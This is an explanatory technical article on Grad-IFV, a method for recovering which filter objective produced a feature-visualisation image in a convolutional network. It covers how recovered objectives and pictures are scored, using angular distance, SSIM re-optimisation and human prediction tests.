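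The three-output network shows why this removes real targets and keeps trivial solutions. For an image optimised for output 1, the nearly cancelling mixtures span a plane containing (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). For output 2, the plane contains (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The planes share (1, 1, 1), so the first principal angle is 0° and the algorithm keeps that direction. The other pair of principal directions, (2, −1, −1) and (−1, 2, −1), are 60° apart ignoring sign, so the algorithm drops them. If both images had been optimised for output 1, the algorithm would have kept the target as well.

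If the threshold ρ is too low, the algorithm misses trivial directions whose singular values are small but not negligible. If it is too high, each subspace includes directions that affect the outputs, and some of them may remain after the merging.

Whether a direction survives also depends on the order of merging. Suppose three samples each contribute one direction, at 0°, 40° and 60° in the same plane. Merging the first two gives 20°, which is 40° from the third and close enough for a direction to survive. Merging the last two first gives 50°, which is too far from 0°, so no direction survives.

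Averaging all the subspaces at once would avoid the problem of order. *The Flag Median and FlagIRLS* (Mankovich, King and colleagues, 2022) describes an existing method for this, the flag mean, which puts the basis vectors of all the subspaces as the columns of one matrix and takes its singular value decomposition. The directions with the largest singular values are those the subspaces share most. For the three-output network, with one image per output, (1, 1, 1) has a singular value of 1.73 and every direction perpendicular to it has 1.22. This method would still require choosing how many directions to keep, and Reinbold and Westermann did not test it.

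### Ten class outputs

Reinbold and Westermann tested the restriction on the ten class outputs of two DenseNets. They trained one on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and the other similarly but without images of class 4. Each class output is already a single number, so it needed no aggregation. They used 290 random target objectives and the ten single classes, with k = 2.

Without a restriction, Grad-IFV failed on both networks, so the cosine term doesn't prevent this kind of failure. To find out why, the researchers wrote each target as a combination of the singular vectors, ordered from the smallest singular value upward, and averaged the squared coefficients over all 300 targets. In the GoogLeNet experiment, nearly all the weight was on the first vector. Here, the second vector also had substantial weight in the normal network, as did the third in the network that had never seen class 4. In each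 network, the vectors before that one spanned nearly the same directions for every image, even though the targets differed.

They then ran the algorithm on the first 32 of the 300 Jacobians. They searched between 0 and 1 for all the values of ρ that gave critical spaces of different dimensions, instead of choosing ρ by hand. This took about half a second per space.

| Network | Dimensions of C | Excluded directions |
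|---|---|---|
| All ten classes | 9 | (1, …, 1) |
| Never shown class 4 | 9 | (1, …, 1) |
| Never shown class 4 | 8 | (1, …, 1) and class 4 alone |

The excluded directions are the ones we would expect from the training. Weight decay accounts for (1, …, 1), and when class 4 is missing from the training data, nothing pushes the network to vary that output from image to image. The algorithm had no information about which class was missing, so finding it is good evidence that the algorithm detects real trivial solutions.

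The second network has two candidate spaces, and the Jacobians alone don't show which one to use. Reinbold and Westermann choose by testing each space on images with known targets. For each space, they recover the objectives, project the recovered and true objectives onto the allowed subspace, and measure the angles between them. They keep the space with the smallest angles, which they can then use for images with unknown targets. The nine-dimensional space worked well for the normal network and the eight-dimensional one for the other.

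This test slightly favours smaller spaces, because projection removes differences as well as trivial solutions. In a one-dimensional space, every answer would look perfect. The effect is small here, since the typical angle between two random directions is about 72° in ten dimensions and 69° in eight. It could matter in a layer where the candidate spaces differ by dozens of dimensions. Comparing each space's error with that of random guesses in the same space would correct for it.

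The restriction also limits what a good score means. For the second network, if a target has weights of 0.6 on class 1 and 0.8 on class 4, projection removes the class 4 component, and even a perfect score afterward doesn't measure whether that component was recovered. The excluded directions are also approximate, so the removed part of a target can still affect the image slightly, which complicates any score based on image similarity.

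## Scoring a recovered objective

Anyone who made the test image knows its target objective and can measure the estimate's distance from it. For an image of unknown origin, the best available check is whether the image behaves like the result of a finished search for the estimated objective. Reinbold and Westermann used both checks, and the results don't always agree.

### Angular distance

For a target objective x and a recovered objective x*, both of length 1, the angular distance in degrees is

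```
distance = 180/π · min( arccos(x·x*), arccos(−x·x*) )
```

The two terms are the angles from x to x* and from x to −x*. The distance is the smaller angle, so it ranges from 0° to 90°. It ignores sign because Grad-IFV determines the objective only up to sign.

In the GoogLeNet layer, Grad-IFV's estimates were typically about 10° from their targets. At that angle, 97% of an estimate's squared weight lies along the target. If the target is a single filter, the remaining 3% could be one wrong filter with a weight of 0.17, or all 511 other filters with weights of about 0.008 each. The angle is the same in both cases, although the single wrong filter would be more misleading. The feature response was typically 45° from the target, which puts half of its squared weight elsewhere.

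### What a guess would score

The angle between two random vectors depends strongly on the number of filters, n. The density of the angle θ between two random unit vectors in n dimensions is proportional to (sin θ)^(n−2) (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013, *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*). With two filters, the exponent is 0, so every angle is equally likely. With 512 filters, the exponent is 510, so the density is negligible except close to 90°. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the cosine is typically of the order of 1/√n, which for 512 filters is 0.044, or an angle of 87.5°.

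*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) treats a cosine as significant if it is more than three standard deviations from zero, which happens for fewer than 0.3% of random pairs. With 512 filters, any angle below about 82° passes that test, and a random guess has less than a 1 in 10⁷⁵ chance of landing within 45°. With ten outputs, that chance is about 1.5%, so a 45° angle is much weaker evidence in a small layer.

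These figures assume that the guess can have negative weights, but Reinbold and Westermann's targets have none, and someone who knows this can guess much better. Suppose every weight in both vectors is the absolute value of a draw from a standard normal distribution, before scaling to length 1. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) approximates the expected cosine by multiplying the means of matching entries, adding the products, and dividing by both vectors' lengths, estimated from the mean squares. Each entry has a mean of √(2/π), or about 0.80, and a mean square of 1. For vectors with n entries, the sum is 2n/π and each estimated length is √n, which gives a cosine of 2/π, or about 0.64. This corresponds to an angle of 50°, which rarely varies by more than a few degrees with 512 filters.

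This lower chance level applies only to dense targets, in which most filters have some weight. A dense, non-negative guess is about 88° from a single-filter target, and two different single filters are exactly 90° apart. A fair baseline therefore needs the same signs and sparsity as the targets. The feature response's 45° would be barely better than a guess for a dense target, but far better than a guess for a single filter.

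### Drawing the test targets

Reinbold and Westermann control sparsity with a measure from Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*. For a vector x with n entries, it is

```
sparseness(x) = ( √n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²) ) / ( √n − 1 )
```

The ratio in the numerator is 1 when only one entry is nonzero and √n, its maximum, when all entries have the same size. The rest of the formula rescales the ratio so that a single filter scores 1 and equal weights score 0. For (3, 4, 0, 0), the ratio is 7/5 = 1.4 and the sparseness is (2 − 1.4)/(2 − 1) = 0.6.

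*DeepHoyer* (2019) cites a survey in which the Hoyer measure met five of six criteria for a good sparsity measure, more than any other common one. But *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) cautions that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. For example, (10, 1, 1, 1) has no zeros but scores 0.72, higher than the 0.59 for (1, 1, 0, 0).

Targets drawn uniformly from all directions nearly all have the same sparseness. In a random direction, the average size of an entry is about 0.80 times the root mean square, so the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm is about 0.80√n. For 512 filters this gives a sparseness of 0.21, and almost every draw falls within 0.03 of it. The largest weight is typically about 0.14, which puts the nearest single filter about 82° away, so we would learn nothing about single filters from an experiment with such targets.

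Drawing the sparseness first, as Reinbold and Westermann do, spreads the targets evenly over the scale from 0 to 1. For 512 filters, the scores correspond to these mixtures:

| Sparseness | Equally weighted filters with that score | Angle from equal weights on all 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 297 | 40° |
| 0.5 | 140 | 59° |
| 0.75 | 41 | 74° |
| 0.9 | 10 | 82° |
| 1 | 1 | 87° |

Most of the random targets are still broad mixtures. An equal mixture of three filters has a sparsity score of 0.97, and one would expect only about five of the 150 random GoogLeNet targets to be at least that sparse. The 150 added single filters cover the sparsest case, but the experiment hardly tests mixtures of two or three filters.

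The last column gives the error from always guessing equal weights, as a baseline. For non-negative targets, this error depends only on the sparseness, and it averages about 72° over the 300 GoogLeNet targets. Grad-IFV's 10° is far better. For a classifier with ten outputs, the same guess is (1, …, 1), the trivial solution from the previous section. It would average about 46° from the randomly drawn targets without using the image, so an error of 46° in that setting is no better than the baseline.

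### How the target divides among the singular vectors

A large angle shows that the estimate is wrong but gives little idea of why. To find out, Reinbold and Westermann use the breakdown from the DenseNet experiment, where they wrote each target as a sum of the singular vectors with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on. Each share αᵢ is the average of cᵢ², and α₁ belongs to the smallest singular value.

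In the three-output example from the previous section, the target (1, 0, 0) has coefficients of 0.58, 0.82 and 0, ignoring signs, so its shares are 0.33, 0.67 and 0. The first share is for the trivial solution, and the second is for the vector that Grad-IFV returns when we exclude that solution.

Since Grad-IFV returns the first vector, c₁ is the cosine between the estimate and the target, and α₁ close to 1 means success. Reinbold and Westermann approximate the angle in degrees as 90(1 − c₁²). This is exact at 0°, 45° and 90° but understates small angles, giving 2.7° for a true angle of 10°. A first share of 0.97 looks almost perfect in a bar chart but corresponds to an error of about 10°.

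When α₁ is low, the remaining shares help show whether a repair is possible. If α₂ is large and the first vector is nearly the same for every image, that vector is probably a trivial solution, and excluding it should help. The DenseNet classifiers behaved this way. If the target is spread over dozens of vectors, excluding a few directions can't make it the first vector. Reinbold and Westermann found this pattern in layers with many filters after they dropped the cosine term.

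A moderate α₁ can be misleading with non-negative targets. For ten outputs and uniformly drawn sparseness, (1, …, 1) has an average squared cosine of about 0.47 with the targets, so the first share could be nearly one half even though the returned vector doesn't depend on the image. Averaging also hides differences between images. Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 could mean that every target lies halfway between the first two vectors, or that half of the targets match the first vector and half match the second.

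### Re-optimising the image

Angles and shares both require the true target. The re-optimisation test doesn't, so it can also check estimates for images of unknown origin:

1. Start from the optimised input instead of random pixels.
2. Run 500 steps of Adam, with the objective under test in the score S.
3. Measure how similar the images before and after are, using SSIM.

If the image is already an optimum for the tested objective, the search should barely change it. This test takes about 0.7 seconds for a GoogLeNet image. Reinbold and Westermann ran it with the recovered objective, the true target, the feature response and a random objective.

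A correct answer can pass the re-optimisation test even if it scores badly by angle. In the three-output network, the objectives (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) are interchangeable, and re-optimising for either would leave the image in place. Before projection, though, they are 90° apart, which is the maximum distance.

A useless objective can also get a perfect score. An objective made only of dead filters has no gradient, so Adam would leave the image unchanged and SSIM would be exactly 1. A high score is meaningful only if such trivial solutions are excluded.

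### SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed SSIM to compare a distorted photograph with the original. It slides a window of 11 by 11 pixels over both images, giving more weight to pixels near the centre of the window, and multiplies three terms at each position:

```
luminance:  l = (2 μ_A μ_B + C1) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C1)
contrast:   c = (2 σ_A σ_B + C2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)
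structure:  s = (σ_AB + C3) / (σ_A σ_B + C3)

SSIM = l · c · s
```

Here μ_A and μ_B are the mean brightnesses of the two patches, σ_A and σ_B are their standard deviations, and σ_AB is their covariance. The luminance term falls as the means move apart, and the contrast term falls as the standard deviations move apart. The structure term is nearly the correlation between the patches, so it is high when both get brighter and darker in the same places, and negative when one gets brighter where the other gets darker. The constants prevent division by zero. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they are C1 = 0.0001, C2 = 0.0009 and C3 = 0.00045. The score for the whole image is the average over all positions.

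Suppose patch A has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, patch B has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.9:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Luminance | 0.98 |
| Contrast | 0.80 |
| Structure | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.71 |

Wang and colleagues give reference points for SSIM scores. They distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, all with nearly the same mean squared error. The SSIM was 0.99 after brightening, 0.92 after stretching the contrast, 0.77 after scattering black and white pixels over the image, 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after heavy compression. SSIM also predicted people's ratings of 344 compressed photographs better than the three alternatives they tested.

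### What happens to the images

In the GoogLeNet layer, almost all the images stayed stable when Reinbold and Westermann re-optimised them for the recovered objective. Re-optimising for the feature response changed them clearly more, and in many cases about as much as a random objective did.

The gradient formula from the section on Grad-IFV explains why this happens even though the image already produces exactly this response. When the objective points along the response, the cosine is already 1 and can't rise, so the search starts by strengthening every filter in proportion to its current activation. An image optimised for stripes would get more of everything the stripes happen to activate. Reinbold and Westermann compare this to DeepDream, which changes a picture by amplifying whatever a layer detects in it. The result is direct evidence that an image generally isn't an optimum for its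 own response.

Even the true target gives an SSIM below 1. Reinbold and Westermann attribute this to Adam, which uses running averages of each variable's gradient and squared gradient to set how far it moves. At the first step, both averages come from a single gradient, so the variable moves by about the full step size however small that gradient is. This moves the search away from even a nearly perfect optimum. The search usually returns to a broad peak, but it can move from a narrow one to a completely different optimum. The true target's score is therefore a better benchmark for the recovered objective than 1.

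Reinbold and Westermann call an image unstable if re-optimising it for its true target gives an SSIM below 0.7. In the ten-output experiments, Grad-IFV could not accurately recover the targets of these images, as expected for a method that assumes the search has found an optimum. Excluding unstable images from an evaluation would be reasonable, but it requires knowing the true target. For an image of unknown origin, only the SSIM for the recovered objective is available, and a low value could come from an unstable image or a wrong estimate.

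### Accurate objectives that fail the test

In the ten-output experiments, every estimate with a large angular distance also had a low SSIM. Even the trivial solutions had a low SSIM, presumably because their outputs were only nearly constant and Adam turned the tiny gradients into full-sized steps. Discarding estimates with a low SSIM would therefore have removed all the bad ones.

It would also have removed some good ones. Reinbold and Westermann found a cluster of stable images with a small angle but a low SSIM. In each case, a notable part of the target lay in directions that the critical space excludes. They project both vectors before comparing them, so the angle leaves that part out, but re-optimisation includes it.

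The earlier target had weights of 0.6 on class 1 and 0.8 on class 4, for the network that never saw class 4. If we ignore the (1, …, 1) direction, a perfect estimate after projection is class 1 alone, and the angular distance is 0°. If the class 4 output were constant, re-optimising for class 1 would leave the image unchanged. But the output varies slightly, so the original search adjusted the image for it, and the new search undoes some of that adjustment. The cluster is evidence that the excluded directions have a small effect.

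Filtering by SSIM probably also changes which kinds of target remain. Non-negative targets with nearly equal weights overlap most with (1, …, 1), so projection removes the most from them and they are the most likely to fail the test. The remaining sample would contain too many sparse targets, and its average error would be a poorer measure of the error on broad mixtures.

### Criticisms of SSIM

SSIM can miss changes in colour, which matters for this test. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) points out that people usually convert colour images to grey before computing it, and shows pairs of visibly different colours that score about 0.99. If re-optimisation turned a red texture into a green one of the same brightness, SSIM on the grey images would be close to 1, even though a colour-sensitive filter might respond very differently to the two textures.

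SSIM is also oversensitive in dark areas. Its formula gives a score of 0.01 for a black patch compared with one at 10% brightness, but 0.80 for a white patch compared with a mid-grey one. A small change in a nearly black region can therefore lower the average score more than a large change in a bright one.

Fine patterns are the most relevant problem, because Reinbold and Westermann's optimised images contain noise and checkerboards. *Understanding SSIM* reports an SSIM of −0.9964 for two one-pixel checkerboards that are each other's negatives, though they can look identical from a normal viewing distance. Shifting such a checkerboard by one pixel also produces its negative. If a layer averages over positions, the shifted pattern could be just as good an optimum, so a very low SSIM wouldn't prove that the objective was wrong. *CSIM* (2024) describes errors in the other direction, where SSIM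 gives high scores to misaligned images of complex textures and misses small local changes on uniform backgrounds.

SSIM may not measure much beyond ordinary pixel differences. Larkin (2015), in *Structural Similarity Index SSIMplified*, argues that its covariance term is the mean squared error in another form. *Understanding SSIM* cites experiments in which a local mean squared error accounted for at least 93% of the variation in a version of SSIM without the constants. This matters less here than in studies of picture quality, because the test is whether the image moved, and pixel differences are a sensible measure of that.

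The 0.7 cut-off is harder to defend. *A Validation Framework for Quantum Simulation of Spin Dynamics* (2026), which uses SSIM to compare measured and simulated spectra, notes that no universal threshold exists and that interpretation depends on the window size. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) also says that SSIM depends strongly on scale. An 11-pixel window spans a third of the width of a DenseNet image but only 5% of a GoogLeNet image, so a score of 0.7 may reflect different amounts of change in the two. Common implementations also differ in their design choices, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021), so it is risky to reuse one program's threshold in another.

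The comparison between objectives is more reliable, because Reinbold and Westermann start each one from the same image and score them all the same way. They also checked a selection of GoogLeNet images with difference maps, which show the largest change in any colour channel at each pixel and so don't miss changes of hue. In these maps, the recovered objectives mostly produced changes like those from the true targets, while the feature responses added fine-grained changes as large as those from random objectives.

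## How recovery varies with layer, number of filters and set-up

Grad-IFV's 10° error on GoogLeNet is for one layer, one score and one aggregation rule. Reinbold and Westermann list 25 experiments, most of which change at least one of these choices. The table below collects the results for convolutional filters. For some results, Reinbold and Westermann describe the accuracy without giving an angle.

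| Network and layer | Filters | k | Aggregation | Angle from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, inception4c | 512 | 2 | max, then mean | about 10° |
| DenseNet, dense3 | 32 to 342 | 2 | max, then mean | similar to GoogLeNet |
| DenseNet, dense3 | 80 | 2 | mean, or centre value | similar to GoogLeNet |
| SRNet, eighth block | 64 | 2 | max, then mean | 5° at most |
| SRNet, eighth block | 64 | 0 | max, then mean | under 20° |
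| GoogLeNet, inception4c | 96 to 256 | 0 | max, then mean | grows as filters are added |
| GoogLeNet, inception4c | over 256 | 0 | max, then mean | near 90° for most images |
| DenseNet, dense3 | 80 | 0 | max, then mean | close to perfect |
| DenseNet, dense3 | 80 | 0 | mean, or centre value | no useful estimate |
| DenseNet, dense3 | 160 | 0 | max, then mean | much closer than the feature response |
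| DenseNet, dense3 | over 288 | 0 | max, then mean | 70° to 90° for nearly all images |

For comparison, the feature response in the first row's experiment was about 45° from the target.

All of these results come from one 2020 preprint, and no other group appears to have replicated or extended it. Reinbold notes in his doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Measures for Processing and Exploring Large-Scale Data Domains* (2022), that the work had not been peer reviewed. The three network designs are also old. The newest, SRNet, dates from 2018, and none is a transformer.

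### Adding filters

With k = 2, errors grew only slightly as Reinbold and Westermann increased the number of filters from the first 32 in a layer to the whole layer. A few estimates were far off, but re-optimising the images gave low SSIM scores that identified them.

With k = 0, the score is the weighted sum x·y, and adding enough filters makes the estimates very inaccurate. In GoogLeNet, they started to get worse at 96 filters, and beyond 256 most were perpendicular to their targets. In DenseNet, it took more filters to make the estimates worse. With 160 filters, the SSIM after re-optimisation never fell below 0.89, so every image was still close to an optimum for its recovered objective. With more than 288 filters, nearly all the errors were between 70° and 90°.

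One could do better than that without looking at the image. If the targets' sparseness was spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing equal weights on all 342 filters would give an average error of about 56°.

Excluding a few directions worked for the ten class outputs, but it won't fix this problem. In the large layers with k = 0, the first singular vector's share of the target shrinks as filters are added, and the rest of the target splits into many small shares. If 60 vectors each held a sixtieth of the target, removing the first five would only make the sixth vector first, and it would also be about 83° from the target. Reinbold and Westermann conclude that no critical space of the kind their algorithm finds would be enough.

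The paper doesn't explain why extra filters make recovery so much worse, so what follows is inference. The number of filters alone is probably not the cause. If the n rows of a Jacobian pointed in random directions, each with m entries and about the same length, the shortest mixture with a unit-length weight vector would be about 1 − √(n/m) times as long as a single row. That comes to 0.67 for DenseNet's 342 filters and 0.94 for GoogLeNet's 512. A target whose gradient had shrunk to a tenth of its usual length would therefore be easy to distinguish from every false answer.

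Real filters in a layer share the same earlier features, so their gradients can point in nearly the same direction. If two filters have gradients of length 10 that are 5° apart, the mixture (0.71, −0.71) subtracts one from the other and has a gradient of length only 0.6. If the search stopped where the true target's gradient had length 1, Grad-IFV would return this mixture instead. Each added filter creates more chances for such overlap. The overlaps can also differ between images, which would explain why no fixed set of excluded directions helps.

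If this is right, restricting Grad-IFV to non-negative weights might help. Two gradients that point almost the same way can cancel only if their weights have opposite signs, and the targets in these experiments have no negative weights. The restriction would rule out the false answer in the example, although a singular value decomposition could no longer find the solution directly.

It is less clear why k = 2 prevents the failure. Reinbold and Westermann attribute this partly to the matrix Z, which favours objectives near the response. But for a target 45° from the response, Z shortens the vector only to √(½ + ½ · 1/9), or about 0.75, compared with 1 for a perpendicular objective. That 25% advantage seems too small to reduce the error from 90° to 10°.

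The change in the images may matter more. The other part of the paper's explanation is that a search with k = 2 has fewer ways to make an image, because it has to keep the other filters' activations low while raising the target's. The experiments can't separate the two effects, because k changes both the score that the search maximises and the equation that Grad-IFV solves.

### Averaging away an edge

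The aggregation rule can destroy information before Grad-IFV starts. The weights of a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, add up to zero, so the plain mean of its activations ignores every pixel away from the border. A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Here the filter (−1, 0, 1) passes over a white stripe on black:

```
pixels                          0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
activations                       0 1 1 0 -1 -1 0
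largest of each three neighbours    1 1 1 0 0
```

The activations are positive at the left side of the stripe and negative at the right, and their mean is 0, the same as for an entirely black row. Taking the largest of each three neighbouring activations before averaging gives a mean of 0.6, which distinguishes the stripe from a black row. Applying a rectifier before averaging would also work, since it sets the negative values to 0 and gives a mean of 2/7.

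When a filter's weights don't sum to zero, the plain mean of its activations is that sum times the average brightness, apart from the border. Reinbold and Westermann therefore warn that averaging turns any such filter into a detector of colour patches plus some border pattern. Reinbold's dissertation shows this in the first layer of a network. First layers are known to detect edges, but the images optimised for summed activations were uniform in colour except near the borders. The edges appeared when the activations were max-pooled before summing.

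Picking the value at the centre avoids the cancellation, but the optimised pattern then covers only the receptive field of that one position, which may be a few pixels wide in an early layer and most of the image in a late one. This makes images from different layers or networks hard to compare. Reinbold and Westermann chose max-then-mean because it avoids both problems.

Their test with the first 80 filters of DenseNet's dense3 block supports that choice only for k = 0, where max-then-mean gave nearly perfect estimates and both the plain mean and the centre value failed. With k = 2, all three rules worked.

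The Sobel argument explains at most part of this. The filters in dense3 come after many rectifiers, and the earlier layers have already turned edges into positive activations, so taking the plain mean cancels only what the last linear step adds. Taking the centre value cancels nothing. Reinbold and Westermann say that the centre value's dependence on the receptive field poses no immediate problem for recovery, but recovery failed, and the cause is still unknown.

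Accurate recovery with k = 2 also doesn't guarantee a useful picture. If the plain mean of a first-layer edge filter doesn't depend on the interior of the image, nothing steers the search towards drawing an edge there. Grad-IFV might still identify the filter from the border or the colours, but a person looking at the image would learn little about the pattern the filter detects.

### Pixels or waves

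Reinbold and Westermann also changed the variables that the search adjusts. They compared ordinary pixels, an unscaled Fourier transform and a Fourier transform scaled to favour broad waves, on all 512 GoogLeNet filters and all 342 DenseNet filters. The pictures looked clearly different, but recovery accuracy did not change. An image can evidently look poor to a person and still contain enough information to identify its objective.

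This is expected for the unscaled transform, because an invertible change of variables keeps a zero gradient at zero. The scaled version is a better test because real searches stop slightly before the gradient reaches zero. With a scaling factor of one over the frequency, the leftover gradient for a wave with 50 cycles across the image counts one-fiftieth as much as it would without scaling. Scaling made no difference, so leftover gradient in the fine detail probably doesn't limit the accuracy.

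All six of these experiments used k = 2, though, and recovery at k = 2 worked under almost every condition. A comparison at k = 0, where the aggregation rule had a large effect, would have been more likely to reveal a weakness.

SRNet's input is a rendered surface instead of a photograph, so it needed different variables. Each pixel has a depth, a mask value and a direction in which the surface faces. Reinbold and Westermann described the direction by two angles and let one of them run past a full turn, so that the gradient wouldn't jump where the angle wraps around. Their bounds of 5° for k = 2 and 20° for k = 0 hold for both the fixed and the continuous mask. These results are evidence that the method isn't restricted to image classifiers.

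### Depth and other differences between layers

The table does not support a ranking of layers, because it includes only one layer from each network. SRNet and GoogLeNet also differ in task, training, inputs and number of filters, as well as in the depth of the chosen layer. SRNet's good results with k = 0 may be due to its having only 64 filters, since GoogLeNet's results had not started to deteriorate at that size and DenseNet's were nearly perfect with 80.

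Changing the number of filters within one layer is a cleaner comparison, but in DenseNet it can also change the depth the filters come from. Each layer of a dense block adds 12 channels to those it receives. The total of 342 matches the standard 100-layer design, in which 150 channels enter the third block and its 16 layers add the other 192. If the channels are in the usual order, the first 150 filters come from before the block, and later ones come from progressively deeper layers inside it.

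So the "first 80 filters" used to compare aggregation rules would all come from before the block, and going from 160 filters to 342 would add deeper filters as well as more of them. Reinbold and Westermann don't discuss this, but the decline beyond 160 filters could be partly due to depth.

GoogLeNet's inception4c also combines several kinds of filter. In the standard design, the first 128 filters each cover a single position of the previous layer, and the next 256 cover a three-by-three area. The decline with k = 0 starts at 96 filters, before any of the larger filters are included, so a change of filter size can't have started it. This makes GoogLeNet the better evidence that the number of filters itself matters.

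Recovery deteriorated at a smaller number of filters in GoogLeNet than in DenseNet, even though a GoogLeNet image has 49 times as many variables, which gives each filter's gradient far more room to differ from the others. This is also weak evidence against the idea that more pixels make recovery easier, because the two networks differ in their filters, their training data and where the filters sit in the network.

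The results are also not broken down by filter. The GoogLeNet experiment included 150 single-filter targets, so it tested at most 150 of the 512 filters individually, and the reported angles pool these targets with the mixtures. The results therefore don't show whether Grad-IFV identifies curve detectors more reliably than texture detectors.

A test of how depth affects recovery would draw the same number of filters at random from each of several layers of one trained network, with k and the aggregation rule held fixed. GoogLeNet would suit this well. According to Reinbold's dissertation, its layers have up to 832 filters, so the same experiment could also check whether k = 2 still works beyond 512 filters.

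### Images from another network

Researchers have found similar filters in different networks by comparing many optimised images by eye. Reinbold and Westermann hoped to automate this by optimising an image in network A and applying Grad-IFV to it in network B.

An image optimised for network A also contains fine detail that suits only network A. Suppose each network has a stripe detector that also responds to its own pattern of faint noise. Optimising the image in A produces the stripes and A's noise, but not B's. Adding B's noise would still increase the activation of B's stripe detector, so that detector's gradient is far from zero when we measure it in B.

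Here is a made-up example with k = 0. The image has two variables, the strength of the stripes (s) and the strength of B's noise pattern (t). B's stripe detector responds most at s = 1 and t = 1, but the image from A has s = 1 and t = 0:

```
B's stripe detector:   5 − 2(s − 1)² − 2(t − 1)²     gradient (0, 4)
an unrelated filter:   responds weakly to both       gradient (0.5, 0.5)
```

Grad-IFV returns (0.13, −0.99), which is 83° from the stripe detector and close to the unrelated filter. Although the stripes are perfect, the unrelated filter has the shorter gradient because it is less sensitive to everything.

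More optimisation steps in A wouldn't help here, unlike when a search is stopped early, because the image is already optimal for A. Reinbold and Westermann expect the image to be far from an optimum in another network as long as the score remains sensitive to noise and high frequencies.

Fel and colleagues' tests on class images suggest that images from a different kind of search can carry over to another network much better. VGG16 recognised far more of the images made by MACO than of those made by the Fourier method. But recognition only requires the right class to have the largest output, while Grad-IFV requires a gradient close to zero, which is far stricter. The scores also cover only class outputs, whose labels already match between networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the comparison with the same limitation.

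MACO's random crops and added noise are a further obstacle because, as with random shifts, the gradient at the finished image may not be zero. Grad-IFV in its present form therefore can't invert the images most likely to transfer, even in the network that produced them.

In his dissertation, Reinbold writes that Grad-IFV needs significant improvements, and he proposes averaging the Jacobian over many copies of the image, each slightly shifted, rotated or rescaled, or given a little random noise. Gradients for fine detail tend to change sign between copies and cancel, while gradients for broad patterns stay much the same.

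If averaging reduced the entries for t in the example to a tenth of their values, the gradients would be (0, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.05), and Grad-IFV would return an objective only 12° from the stripe detector. Averaging would be slow, however, because each copy needs its own Jacobian. At the speed Reinbold and Westermann measured, 50 copies of a GoogLeNet image would take about 35 seconds, twice as long as making the image.

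Reinbold also proposes changing the networks through robust training, which teaches a network to give the same answer when someone slightly alters an image to mislead it. This discourages the network from relying on faint noise. Other methods for interpreting networks work notably better after such training. Reinbold believes Grad-IFV would too, enough to make matching filters between networks practical, but he reports no experiment on this.

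The university page *M.Sc. Christian Reinbold* lists two bachelor's theses he supervised on the unsolved parts, *Robustness of Inverse Feature Visualization* and *Inverting Feature Visualization Using Image Priors*. His list of publications includes no follow-up paper.

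## Scoring a recovered picture

Unlike a recovered objective, a picture of the pattern that a trained filter responds to most strongly cannot be compared with a known answer, because nobody chose that pattern.

If the picture shows what the filter responds to, someone who has studied the picture should be able to predict the filter's responses to new images. Anyone can check the predictions by running those images through the network and reading off the activations.

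Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, built a forced-choice prediction test on this idea:

1. Pick a filter and take the mean of its activation map as its response. The mean comes before the rectifier, so it can be negative.
2. Show a participant nine reference images that push the response as high as possible and nine that push it as low as possible.
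3. Show two new photographs, called queries, one from near the top of the filter's ranking of 50,000 photographs and one from the bottom.
4. Have the participant pick the query that activates the filter more strongly.
5. Repeat with other filters and count the share of correct picks.

Guessing gives a score of 50%. If a participant knows the answer in some trials and guesses in the rest, a score of p means they know it in a fraction 2p − 1 of all trials, so a score of 75% means they know half the answers.

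### Photographs against optimised images

Borowski and colleagues tested GoogLeNet (Inception V1). Some reference images came from Olah and colleagues' optimisation method, with its reward for varied images. Others were the photographs that activated the filter most and least strongly, which the researchers had intended as a baseline.

The first experiment had ten participants familiar with convolutional networks and covered 45 filters. The second had 23 participants, covered 80 filters, and also varied the number of reference images.

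| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with optimised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nine strongest, nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second | nine strongest, nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second | one strongest | 65% | 73% |

Participants in the first experiment scored close to 50% without any reference images. After the correction for guessing, they knew 64% of the answers with optimised images and 84% with photographs, so the optimised images conveyed something about the filters, but less than the photographs did. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

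Borowski and colleagues describe the second experiment as a replication. It produced the same ranking, but the score for optimised images fell by ten points while the score for photographs barely changed. Either the different participants or the mostly different filters could explain this, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

The queries are also photographs, which might seem to give photographic references an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural images, and that supporters of optimised images had claimed these images show a filter's preferences more precisely. The reply is reasonable, but it limits the result to how well a picture predicts responses to photographs. An optimised image could be a better guide to responses to other kinds of images.

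The optimised images do lie well outside it. They activated the filters about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search once the activation reached the photographs' level, but the resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features.

### Which filters people get right

The results varied little with depth. In the first experiment, only the lowest and highest of the nine layers tested seemed slightly harder, with both kinds of reference image. Borowski and colleagues had expected optimised images to make early layers easier, since early filters detect simple things like stripes. For one early filter, the photographs showed a preference for one stripe direction surprisingly clearly, while the line directions in the optimised images looked random. Even so, seven of ten participants picked the right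 query using the optimised images, and eight of ten did using the photographs.

Expertise made no significant difference either. The 13 lay participants in the second experiment did about as well as the 10 experts, and both groups did better with photographs. Because participants didn't need expertise, it was practical to run later experiments online with paid volunteers.

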